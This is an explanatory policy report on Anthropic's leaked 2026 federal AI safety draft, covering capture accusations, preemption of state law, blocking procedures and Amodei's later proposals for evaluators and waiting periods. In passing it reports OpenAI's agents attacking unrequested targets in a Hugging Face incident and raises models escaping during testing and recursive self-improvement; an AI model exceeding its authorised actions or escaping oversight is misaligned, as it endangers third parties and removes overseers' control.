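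A bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would be easier to combine with the draft. Their bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Government tests would also give Commerce its own evidence to take to a judge, so it would depend less on an evaluator the developer had chosen. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

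None of these bills was close to passing when the draft leaked. Roll Call reported in mid-September that no AI safety bill had nearly enough support, and two weeks later the Senate talks had stopped. Anthropic's text was therefore more likely to affect a compromise, if the senators resumed their talks after the election, than to displace a bill that would otherwise have become law that autumn.

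## What Silicon Valley critics objected to

Long before Anthropic's draft leaked, some technology investors had accused the company of using regulation to protect its business. When Anthropic published its Framework in June, Axios predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". The draft gave these critics an obvious example, because Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, had written a bill about how the government should treat such companies.

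No prominent investor or founder appears to have criticized the leaked text under their own name in October. Most of the criticism on record comes from the year before the leak, when investors attacked Anthropic's lobbying in general, or from the days after Amodei's post in early December. Unlike the safety advocates, these critics rarely discussed particular clauses.

### Who the critics are

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies benefit themselves by shaping the regulation meant to restrain them. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging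 startups.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House. On the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic", according to Fortune (2026). He also said Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Baker's account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

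Amodei's December post drew more criticism. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, reported nearly 1.9 million views and translated several replies. Alexey Fateev asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing American law, and accused Amodei of wanting to control who can develop AI. Nick Dorsey claimed that Amodei was trying to ban open-source models, which anyone can download and run. An anonymous account called Markets & Mayhem said Amodei had tried to destroy the chipmaker Nvidia because open models threatened his business. The article gives no occupation for Fateev or Dorsey, so they may not work in the industry.

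Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, replied with a six-step list. In his account, chief executives draft laws to regulate themselves, they set up political action committees to fund politicians, and those politicians pass the laws. Regulators then get broad discretion, the industry shapes how they use it, and consumers suffer. Massie put AI at about step three.

These critics want different things. Sacks wants less regulation, especially from the states, and Dorsey objects to what he sees as a plan to restrict open models. Fateev and Massie object to who is writing the laws, but they do not say in their posts what rules they would accept from anyone else. Investors are divided too. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly defended Anthropic against Sacks in 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

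### Should a company write the rules for itself?

Fateev's question also troubles people who favour regulation. Noah (2026), a magazine columnist and not a Silicon Valley figure, published *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* a month before the leak. He called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation and wanted strong rules, but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI write them.

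Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, gave Anthropic some credit in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), because he considered a test that a court can enforce much more useful than voluntary principles. But he thought companies tend to write rules they can already meet. He expected the important choices to be in the definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent", not in the headline provisions.

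The draft largely supports his view. Its main provisions, independent evaluation and a power to block dangerous models, sound strict, but there are problems in details such as the lack of standards for evaluators and the instruction to consider how a block would harm the developer. Anthropic would benefit from both.

Companies do have knowledge that legislators need. Amodei argued in his December post, which 凤凰网 translated, that training and releasing models had taught Anthropic how a rule might work in practice, including the bad incentives it might create. A congressional office with few staff would struggle to write a sensible definition of a covered model without asking someone who builds such models.

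But Anthropic could offer that knowledge without keeping its draft private. In 2024 it made its suggestions for a California bill in public letters, so opponents could dispute them before legislators voted. Outsiders could read the 2026 draft only because somebody leaked it.

### The complaint about casualty figures

Many people outside the policy world focused mainly on the draft's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life".

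Taken literally, the complaint is wrong. Neely, who does not support company-written laws, pointed out that a threshold for blocking a release "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". A developer whose model killed ten people could still face lawsuits.

An Illinois bill from the same year, SB 3444, would have excused developers from liability for harm above a set threshold. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's draft instead gives the government more power to act when the expected disaster is larger.

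The charge that the draft puts a price on life is also weak. The draft makes 50 casualties and $1 billion alternatives, but does not state that they are equally bad. Even if it did, $1 billion divided by 50 is $20 million a person, more than the roughly $13 million the US Department of Transportation uses for a life when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Regulators routinely make such calculations and would protect fewer people if they refused to.

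Anthropic took the figures from California law, but it chose to use them to limit when the government could stop a model, which would benefit Anthropic. The critics are right to ask why Anthropic should make that choice. Their complaint would be stronger if they said the draft gives Commerce no way to prevent a smaller disaster, rather than that it makes one acceptable.

### Would the draft entrench the largest companies?

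If Anthropic designed the rules to keep out competitors, as the capture argument holds, they should be cheap for Anthropic to follow and expensive for smaller companies. Two weeks before the leak, Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's revenue kept accelerating, the company needed AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" (a market that a few companies dominate).

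The leaked draft kept the Framework's thresholds of 10^25 computing operations and $500 million in revenue. Reports on the draft do not mention the Framework's alternative to the revenue threshold, $1 billion a year in research spending, so it is unclear whether Anthropic kept that too.

The computing threshold of 10^25 operations would do little on its own to protect startups, because a well-funded one could afford to reach it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^25 operations would take about seven million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $14 million to $21 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

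The revenue test protects startups. A company with $30 million in sales could train a model well above the computing threshold and have no obligations under the draft. Most AI startups build products on other companies' models rather than train frontier models. Anthropic had used the same argument for California's SB 53, praising its exemptions for smaller companies that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that the California law also has a $500 million revenue threshold.

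If Anthropic did drop the spending test, the draft would burden newcomers even less. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing on sale would have no duties under it. That would be a strange choice for a company trying to keep out new competitors. It would also be a safety concern, because such a laboratory could still train a dangerous model.

Companies just above the threshold have more reason to complain, because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. Suppose two evaluations a year, plus the staff to handle them, cost a developer $10 million. That would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.015% for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue Tech Times UK put at $65 billion in October.

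The FRONTIER Act would burden these mid-sized developers less, because it would require a licensed evaluator only for developers it classes as "very large". Anthropic's draft would require independent evaluations of every developer it covers, including one earning $600 million a year. This difference is the best numerical evidence for the capture argument, since a company of that size might become a serious competitor.

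But a 2% cost would not stop a company that could otherwise compete with Anthropic, and the real cost might be lower. If Bullock is right that audits will be cheap, the evaluations would not keep anyone out of the market. It is hard to argue both that the draft requires too little of developers and that it requires so much that only the largest companies can comply.

The largest developers would gain much more from the draft's limits on the states and on Commerce than startups, which would gain little because the state laws on frontier models mostly don't apply to them.

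Like Sacks, the safety advocates Hashim and Mowshowitz accuse Anthropic of writing rules for its own benefit. Hashim wrote that the draft reads like "Anthropic’s business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns", and Mowshowitz thought the company seemed to be putting those interests first on blocking. But Sacks thinks the rules would be too heavy for everyone else, whereas Hashim and Mowshowitz think they would be too light for Anthropic. The numbers support Hashim and Mowshowitz's view more than Sacks's.

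### Open models and the rest of the industry

Dorsey's claim about open-source models is hard to support from the draft. None of its reported provisions bans them, and a small developer could publish its models without any new duties. But a large developer that published its weights could not obey an order to stop people using a model that thousands had already downloaded. Its lawyers might therefore advise against publishing, so the draft could discourage the release of the largest open models.

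The Framework also contains a measure that would help Anthropic against cheaper competitors. It proposes channels for large developers to tell the government and each other about "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one without permission. The leading developers have good security reasons to want to stop this, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. They also have commercial reasons, because distillation is one way for a smaller company to catch up.

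The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other big technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. This split seems to count against the capture argument, because if evaluation rules protected all the leading developers, Google and OpenAI should have wanted them too.

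A defender of Sacks could argue that Anthropic wanted an advantage over Google and OpenAI, not over startups. This is plausible, because Anthropic already publishes much of what these laws require and works with outside evaluators, so a new requirement would change its rivals' routines more than its own. But Anthropic's federal draft would remove some of that burden on its rivals, since it would require evaluations only every 180 days and would override state rules on outside evaluation, including the Massachusetts one if it passed.

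The alliances were different in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the state's audit law, SB 315, and a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The article interpreted the endorsements as a sign that the leading companies did not expect the law to cost them much. The law covers only the largest developers, so the smaller startups that Andreessen Horowitz backs would have been exempt. Investors might still worry that legislators would later lower the thresholds, or that a startup would grow large enough to be covered.

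### Amodei's reply and the fight over SB 1047

Amodei briefly answered the capture argument in his December post. He said he had studied the question in 2024, including by reading public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how officials and interest groups pursue their own interests through government. He concluded that capture does happen in some industries but said, without explaining why, that the way critics apply the idea to AI regulation makes basically no sense.

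Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had given a fuller argument in 2025, when he called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that simple national standards could protect smaller firms, according to The Decoder. The draft's exemptions partly support him. But public choice theory predicts regulatory capture where a few companies have a lot at stake and the rules are too technical for most voters to follow, which describes frontier AI quite well. Amodei has a good reply to the claim that he wants to crush startups, but not to the broader worry that large companies will write rules that suit themselves.

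He had been reading about regulatory capture because of SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill. Besides a kill switch, the bill would have required safety testing of models costing more than $100 million to develop (THE Journal, *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and much of the technology industry considered the bill too burdensome (Fortune, 2024).

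By Amodei's account, Anthropic agreed with many of the bill's ideas but decided the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral. For several weeks he worked on the bill for hours a day while running a company of 500 people. He wrote several alternative structures for it, discussed them with its sponsors, and drafted most of the letter proposing amendments. Then he tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He believes he almost succeeded, but the companies decided even the amended bill was too strict.

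He says both sides attacked Anthropic for this. An investor he did not name made what he described as extreme, mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose the bill entirely. The attacks from safety advocates surprised him more, and he thinks many of the advocates did not understand the bill's political position.

Reports from the time confirm the public part of this story. According to THE Journal, Senator Wiener revised the bill to appease technology companies, relying partly on Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but added that "we are not certain of this" and that parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". This lukewarm endorsement was still useful to the bill's supporters.

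The safety advocates' complaint was also more substantial than Amodei suggests. The amendments removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before harm had occurred. Critics replied that if very powerful AI was two or three years away, as Anthropic believed, governments needed to start building expertise immediately. Hashim and Bullock made similar complaints about the 2026 draft, objecting to its fixed rules and lack of any power to set standards.

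It is also unclear whether Amodei's approach could have saved the bill. Newsom vetoed the amended version even though Anthropic had cautiously supported it and Elon Musk, who ran the smaller AI company xAI, had endorsed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, whereas the investors had complained that it would hurt small developers.

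### Leading the Future

Amodei thinks safety advocates unintentionally strengthened a coalition against regulation by pushing SB 1047, a bill he considers too strong, and making it too partisan. He says Anthropic spent much of 2025 and 2026 resisting that coalition, partly by funding opposition to a political group called Leading the Future.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February that donors had given it $50 million to help elect members of Congress who support lighter regulation. The donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Leading the Future also spent heavily against Alex Bores, the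 sponsor of New York's frontier law.

Bloomberg Government traces the donors' strategy to the cryptocurrency industry's success in the 2024 elections, not to SB 1047. KQED reported that large business and technology groups also opposed the much milder SB 53 in 2025, although it mostly required companies to disclose their safety practices. A weaker SB 1047 might therefore have faced many of the same opponents. Amodei's argument is better supported by the fact that SB 53 became law despite that opposition, while the stronger SB 1047 did not.

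Anthropic has copied some of its opponents' methods. According to techyes, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network that supported Bores. Massie's second step, in which companies fund politicians, describes both Anthropic and the investors who accuse it of capture. His fourth step, in which regulators gain broad discretion, does not fit the draft, which gives Commerce almost no discretion.

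## What Anthropic promised to change, and what it did

On 16 October, the day Politico published the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson defended it in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny. The statement mentioned no plans to change the draft. Two days later, Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, announced that Anthropic would rewrite part of it.

### Cimino's statement of 18 October

Cimino agreed that the draft could be better and answered criticisms that it overrode too much state law, made blocking a model too hard, set the risk threshold too high, and made the rules too difficult to update. He made a firm promise only about state law.

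On preemption, he wrote that Anthropic planned "to update our discussion language" so that it better matched the June Framework's intentions. He wanted to make it clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc reported on 20 October that Anthropic had told lawmakers about the rewrite and called the existing wording "not precise enough".

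That description understates the problem. The leaked text expressly overrode state rules on outside evaluation, so to give states a role in setting evaluator standards, Anthropic would have to give up part of the override, not just make the wording more precise. Cimino indicated that some of the override would stay, because he wanted to satisfy members of Congress who would not pass a bill without limits on regulation.

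He was less definite about blocking and the risk threshold, and didn't commit Anthropic to changing either. He accepted that the bar for blocking a model could be too high, but defended going through a court and said he looked forward to "continuing the dialogue". He thought it was probably time to look at the threshold again, but didn't suggest a different one.

Cimino put off other questions, including whether Amodei's recent ideas about slowing AI development could become law. He gave no date for the new preemption wording.

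### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz went through the statement point by point on 20 October and concluded that Anthropic was making concessions on details. He wrote that Cimino "does not understand, or at least does not acknowledge, what was centrally wrong".

Mowshowitz thought the main mistake was circulating the draft. He accepted that companies do not usually ask Congress for everything they want. But he thought a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for, and Anthropic seemed willing to settle for very little after a summer of serious incidents. He would have found such a compromise unacceptable "even if the terms were good", so better wording on preemption could not satisfy him.

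This criticism holds only if the draft was what Anthropic wanted from Congress. The spokesperson's first statement supports Mowshowitz, since the spokesperson called the text a "bill" and urged Congress to act on its policies. Cimino's statement supports him less, because Cimino described the text as language for discussion that left out things Anthropic wanted.

A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave a more measured opinion of the draft itself. He saw it as a version of the FRONTIER Act that improved some parts and weakened others. Because the draft would preempt so much state law, he thought it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". By that reasoning, much narrower preemption would probably have made the draft better than no law. Preemption was the one part Anthropic had promised to rewrite, so the promise, if kept, was worth more than his first reaction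 suggests.

### The five elements of the November essay

Anthropic's next major statement on legislation covered much more than preemption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five elements that he thought any effective law on frontier models should contain. The first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), had argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up.

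The first element is a risk assessment when a developer starts training a new frontier model and again when it starts using the model internally. It would cover whether the model behaves as its developer intends (alignment), how well the developer can monitor it, and how secure it is. Developers would also have to tell the public about serious incidents. The October draft required developers to produce a transparency report on each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to Commerce. Amodei's version would be more useful against accidents inside a company, because a model can escape during testing, months before customers can use it.

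The second element is mandatory testing, which Amodei wants done by government agencies, outside organisations they license, or both. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Licensing would let the government turn away incompetent evaluators, which is the main protection against the competition for cheap and easy audits that Bullock predicted. Amodei doesn't say what an organisation would have to show to get a licence, so a weak licensing scheme would still fit his description.

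The third element is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company and have roughly the same access as its employees. They would judge whether its safety practices are good enough and check that the company follows them. The draft required an evaluation every 180 days, and between evaluations the evaluator would depend on what the company chose to report. Amodei had acknowledged this problem in September. Anthropic's reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

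### A waiting period and a broader power to block

The fourth element is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where humans no longer take part in AI development or understand it. Amodei points out that developers already use AI for routine tasks, such as writing code that filters training data, so a ban on all AI assistance would make little sense. He instead proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the period much longer.

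If a developer finished such a model at the start of January, a 60-day rule would require its engineers to keep using older models for their research until early March. Evaluators could use those two months to look for dangerous behaviour before the new model influenced the design of the next one. The rule as Amodei describes it would not stop the developer from selling the model in the meantime.

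The October draft contained nothing like this and left all updates to Congress. An agency that can extend a waiting period can adjust at least one rule without Congress.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that if the rule started in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts.

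The estimates also generously assume that the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by releasing many modest upgrades. A law would have to define "significantly", and probably add up improvements across releases, for the delay to come near Lifland's figures.

The last element is slower development tied to safety. The government could stop a developer from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of capability if the developer's safety and security had not improved to match. Amodei also writes that the government should be able to block commercial releases and internal uses that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public".

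This power is broader than the one in the draft because the new standard has no casualty or damage threshold and does not require imminent danger. It would also clearly cover a model still inside the company, so a developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face breach could not argue that an internal test did not count as a "use".

But "unacceptable" is vague, and somebody has to decide what it means. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, and in his December post he gave the example of going through the courts. So he has widened what the government could block but kept the procedure that Mowshowitz disliked. Lifland thought disputes over these judgments were unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature, but he still preferred government blocking to leaving the decision to the companies.

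### Federal law as a floor

The essay also departs from the draft on state law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be "free to go further in most areas". Under a federal floor, Illinois could keep its audit law, and Massachusetts could require an outside evaluation every four months even if Congress required one only every six. The leaked draft would have overridden both state requirements.

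This is also a change from the June Framework, which, according to The Decoder's summary, let a federal regime preempt state law if it was at least as strict. States could not have gone further on any function Congress had taken over. In November, Amodei's general rule was that states could go further.

His words "primarily" and "most" allowed for exceptions. If those were evaluation and incident reporting, the result would be close to the October draft, but if they were small matters, such as the format of a report, states would lose almost nothing.

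Amodei's position on lawsuits is closer to the draft's. He wrote that a company should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it has complied with every AI law. The draft also preserved state common law on liability. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei on liability and preemption, though he would let federal law override state law only on the specific things that federal law already covers.

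A floor would probably be harder to get through Congress. Republicans who support a federal law mainly because it would replace state laws would gain little from a bill that let California add its own requirements. Amodei may think that growing concern about AI will win enough votes without preemption, or that it is better to ask for more than he expects to get.

### How people received the essay

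Safety advocates' reactions to Amodei's proposals were more mixed than the "chilly reception outside Anthropic" that Terry described in the conservative magazine National Review (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Lifland supported the first three elements outright and was enthusiastic about the waiting period, though he wanted it to be longer. He called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

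Lifland disagreed with Amodei mainly about strategy. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than wait for a model to reach a dangerous level and then argue about whether its safeguards are adequate. He also thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that many years ahead of China, so the two countries would probably need to make a deal. He wants American companies to pause their research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one.

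Amodei wrote in the essay that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, according to 华尔街见闻, he said that the industry should accept a pause if it was truly global and verifiable and included China, but that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone. The two men still disagree about whether the United States should stop first to make a deal more likely.

### What Anthropic did without a law

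Anthropic has already begun to apply some of these ideas to itself. Amodei said in the essay that the company had started working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised in September. Anthropic also committed to an experimental 14-day waiting period and to delaying one pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

These delays do set back a company in a close race, but only modestly. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest waiting period Amodei wants the law to impose. Lifland estimated that if the 14-day wait continued throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He thought the pretraining delay would slow progress by only two or three days, perhaps slightly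 more, because the company's other research would continue.

Anthropic can also end a voluntary measure whenever it likes, and its competitors do not have to adopt it. Amodei hopes they will, and says that other companies often adopt a practice after losing recruits to Anthropic because of it, but a law would not depend on competitors choosing to follow Anthropic.

### Amodei's December post

In early December Bullock posted that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier AI legislation, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. 华尔街见闻 said this post directly prompted Amodei's long reply on X, published on 6 December California time (7 December in Beijing).

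Amodei strongly disagreed with Bullock. In the full text that 凤凰网 translated, he promised that Anthropic would support the five elements from his essay and a federal law that mainly set a floor, and said people would soon see this for themselves. He also insisted that the company had always argued in private for the same things it published in its frameworks and essays.

He said that some congressional offices had asked for a formal version of the Framework, and that he told his team to write one because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about its proposals. He also thought for the first time that a federal AI law might do more than override state laws. The team was working separately on legislative ideas from his September essay, he said, but that work was taking longer because the subject was so new.

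Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. He said the text was too broad on preemption and that the team should not have packaged it to look like a complete bill, because that made it easy to misread after a leak. EconoTimes reported that he also said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

He also said he had not read the draft himself, because it was not a major attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice, as he had with California's SB 1047, spent weeks discussing it with members of Congress, and probably published it.

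This makes it harder to treat the draft as evidence of Amodei's own priorities, because he did not choose to include the clause requiring a judge to consider the developer's losses if he never saw it. But he had told his staff to prepare the text, they gave it to people who write federal law, and a spokesperson defended it when it leaked. An office that received it had no reason to doubt that Amodei had checked it.

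The company's description of the text also changed. In October the spokesperson called it a bill. By December, Amodei said it was not even a first draft of a bill, or the start of a discussion about what AI safety legislation as a whole should look like in 2027. The text partly supports him, because it left penalties and time limits blank and Congress could not have passed it as it stood. But its rules on evaluators, blocking and state law were detailed enough for Congress to use.

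His claim that Anthropic had always been consistent is hard to accept, because he admits in the same post that the draft was too broad on preemption. Compared with the Framework, the draft also lacked standards for evaluators, which he did not list as a mistake.

His better evidence was the company's work with the states. He said that Anthropic had promoted bills stronger than California's SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. Bullock was asking for actions like these. But if Congress had adopted the federal draft, it would have overridden the Illinois audit requirement and any similar rules in the other states' bills, undoing much of what Anthropic had achieved in the states.

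### No revised draft so far

As of 8 December, seven weeks after Cimino's statement, there was no sign that Anthropic had produced the new preemption wording. No revised draft had become public, and no one had reported that the company had sent one to congressional offices.

Anthropic could have revised the bill privately, since the first version became public only through a leak. But Amodei wrote that he was not sure whether Anthropic would draft new legislative language at all, which suggests that the rewrite had at least stopped being a priority. He thought it might be better to offer members of Congress an informal framework they could draw on for their own bills. Anthropic would then support state and federal bills, or propose amendments to them, depending on how closely they matched the ideas in his November essay.

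Leaving the drafting to Congress would address the objection to a company writing its own rules, but it would also make Anthropic's position harder to check. Critics could see how far the draft fell short of the June Framework only because they had the legal text. The November essay is stronger than the Framework, but nobody can tell how its general statements would read as law.

Anthropic's response to other people's bills will therefore be the best evidence. The FRONTIER Act would be a difficult case, because it includes the licensed evaluators that Amodei now wants but prevents states from setting stricter rules on the subjects it covers. By his own test, Anthropic should support the licensing and ask Congress to let the states go further.

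### Which demands Anthropic met

The table lists the main demands and how far Anthropic had moved on each by early December.

| What critics wanted | Cimino in October | Amodei in November and December |
|---|---|---|
| Less preemption | Promised new wording | Federal law should be mainly a floor |
| Standards or licences for evaluators | States should have a role in setting standards | Testing by government or by licensed organisations |
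| Rules that regulators can update | No firm commitment | An agency could lengthen the waiting period |
| A lower risk threshold | Open to discussion, no new figure | "Unacceptable risk", with no figure |
| Blocking a model first and arguing in court later | Defended going to court first | Argued that a court process can be stricter |

Amodei conceded the most on preemption and evaluators. His position on both is now close to what Hashim and Bullock had asked for, and on preemption it leaves states more power than the FRONTIER Act does. He has also accepted that an agency should have some discretion to update the rules, but less than the general power to write and revise standards that the critics wanted.

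Anthropic conceded much less on the government's power to block models. Amodei's new test would let the government act earlier and against more models, but he has not accepted that it should be able to act before a court hears the case. Neither he nor Cimino appears to have answered Calvin's point that a judge should also consider the harm of leaving a model in use. Nor does either appear to have offered to drop the ban on suspensions by state courts and legislatures. A federal floor might make that ban unnecessary, depending on whether Amodei counts blocking among the areas where states may go further.

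These are all changes in what Anthropic says it wants, and none has appeared in legislative text. Bullock's complaint about words and actions therefore still applied after Amodei replied to it.

### Did the criticism cause the change?

Anthropic almost certainly made the October promise because of the backlash. On Friday, it defended the text without reservation. By Sunday, Cimino was answering complaints one by one and promising to change the preemption wording. No other event in those two days would explain the shift. Critics may have persuaded Anthropic that the wording was wrong, or may only have made it too embarrassing to defend, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

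Most of the ideas in the November essay are older. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, almost five weeks before the leak. It had already committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called for governments and industry to control the pace of development. According to Ball, Amodei's two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI and that, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Cimino confirmed in October that Anthropic was trying to turn those ideas into policy. By the end of November, the White House had also endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry, in a document called the Accord on Super Intelligence.

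Anthropic had suggested in June that governments explore licensing, and Amodei's position on licensed testing was a firmer version of that idea. The critics had spent the intervening weeks explaining why self-certification would fail, which may have encouraged him to go further.

The change on preemption is the hardest to explain without the objections. The summer's incidents cannot be the whole reason, because the draft still overrode state law when it was last edited on 29 September, after they happened. Something must have changed Anthropic's public position between then and 30 November, and the most obvious candidate is the backlash, in which preemption was one of the main complaints.

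In the essay, Amodei gave "the urgency of the situation today" as his reason. AI was advancing quickly that autumn, and he wrote that it was surpassing people "in domain after domain", so he may have become more worried about restricting the states. Or he may never have agreed with the draft's broad override, since he had not read it. But even if so, Anthropic moved further towards the states during the autumn, because its Framework had accepted a narrower federal ceiling in June.

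Amodei does not say whether the October criticism influenced his essay. His statement that nobody had pressured Anthropic refers to the June Framework, which it published months before the leak. He also says he predicted in June that AI laws would need to become stronger over time, which makes the November proposals look like the next step in a plan. That account fits the waiting period and the slower pace of development better than it fits preemption, because the company had promised a correction on preemption within two days of the leak.

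Anthropic also had a commercial reason to end the argument quickly. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by 27 October the company had filed the document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public. No evidence connects the filing to the policy change, and investors might just as easily have preferred lighter regulation.

Critics attacked the blocking procedure at least as strongly as the preemption clause, but Anthropic did not give way on it. Seven weeks later, Amodei was still arguing that officials should have to justify a block to someone like a judge. The critics could show that the draft fell short of Anthropic's own Framework on preemption and evaluators, but not on blocking, because the Framework had listed going to court as one of its options. Anthropic also had the most to lose on blocking, since Commerce had forced its models offline in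 June. It may have held its position out of conviction, self-interest or both.
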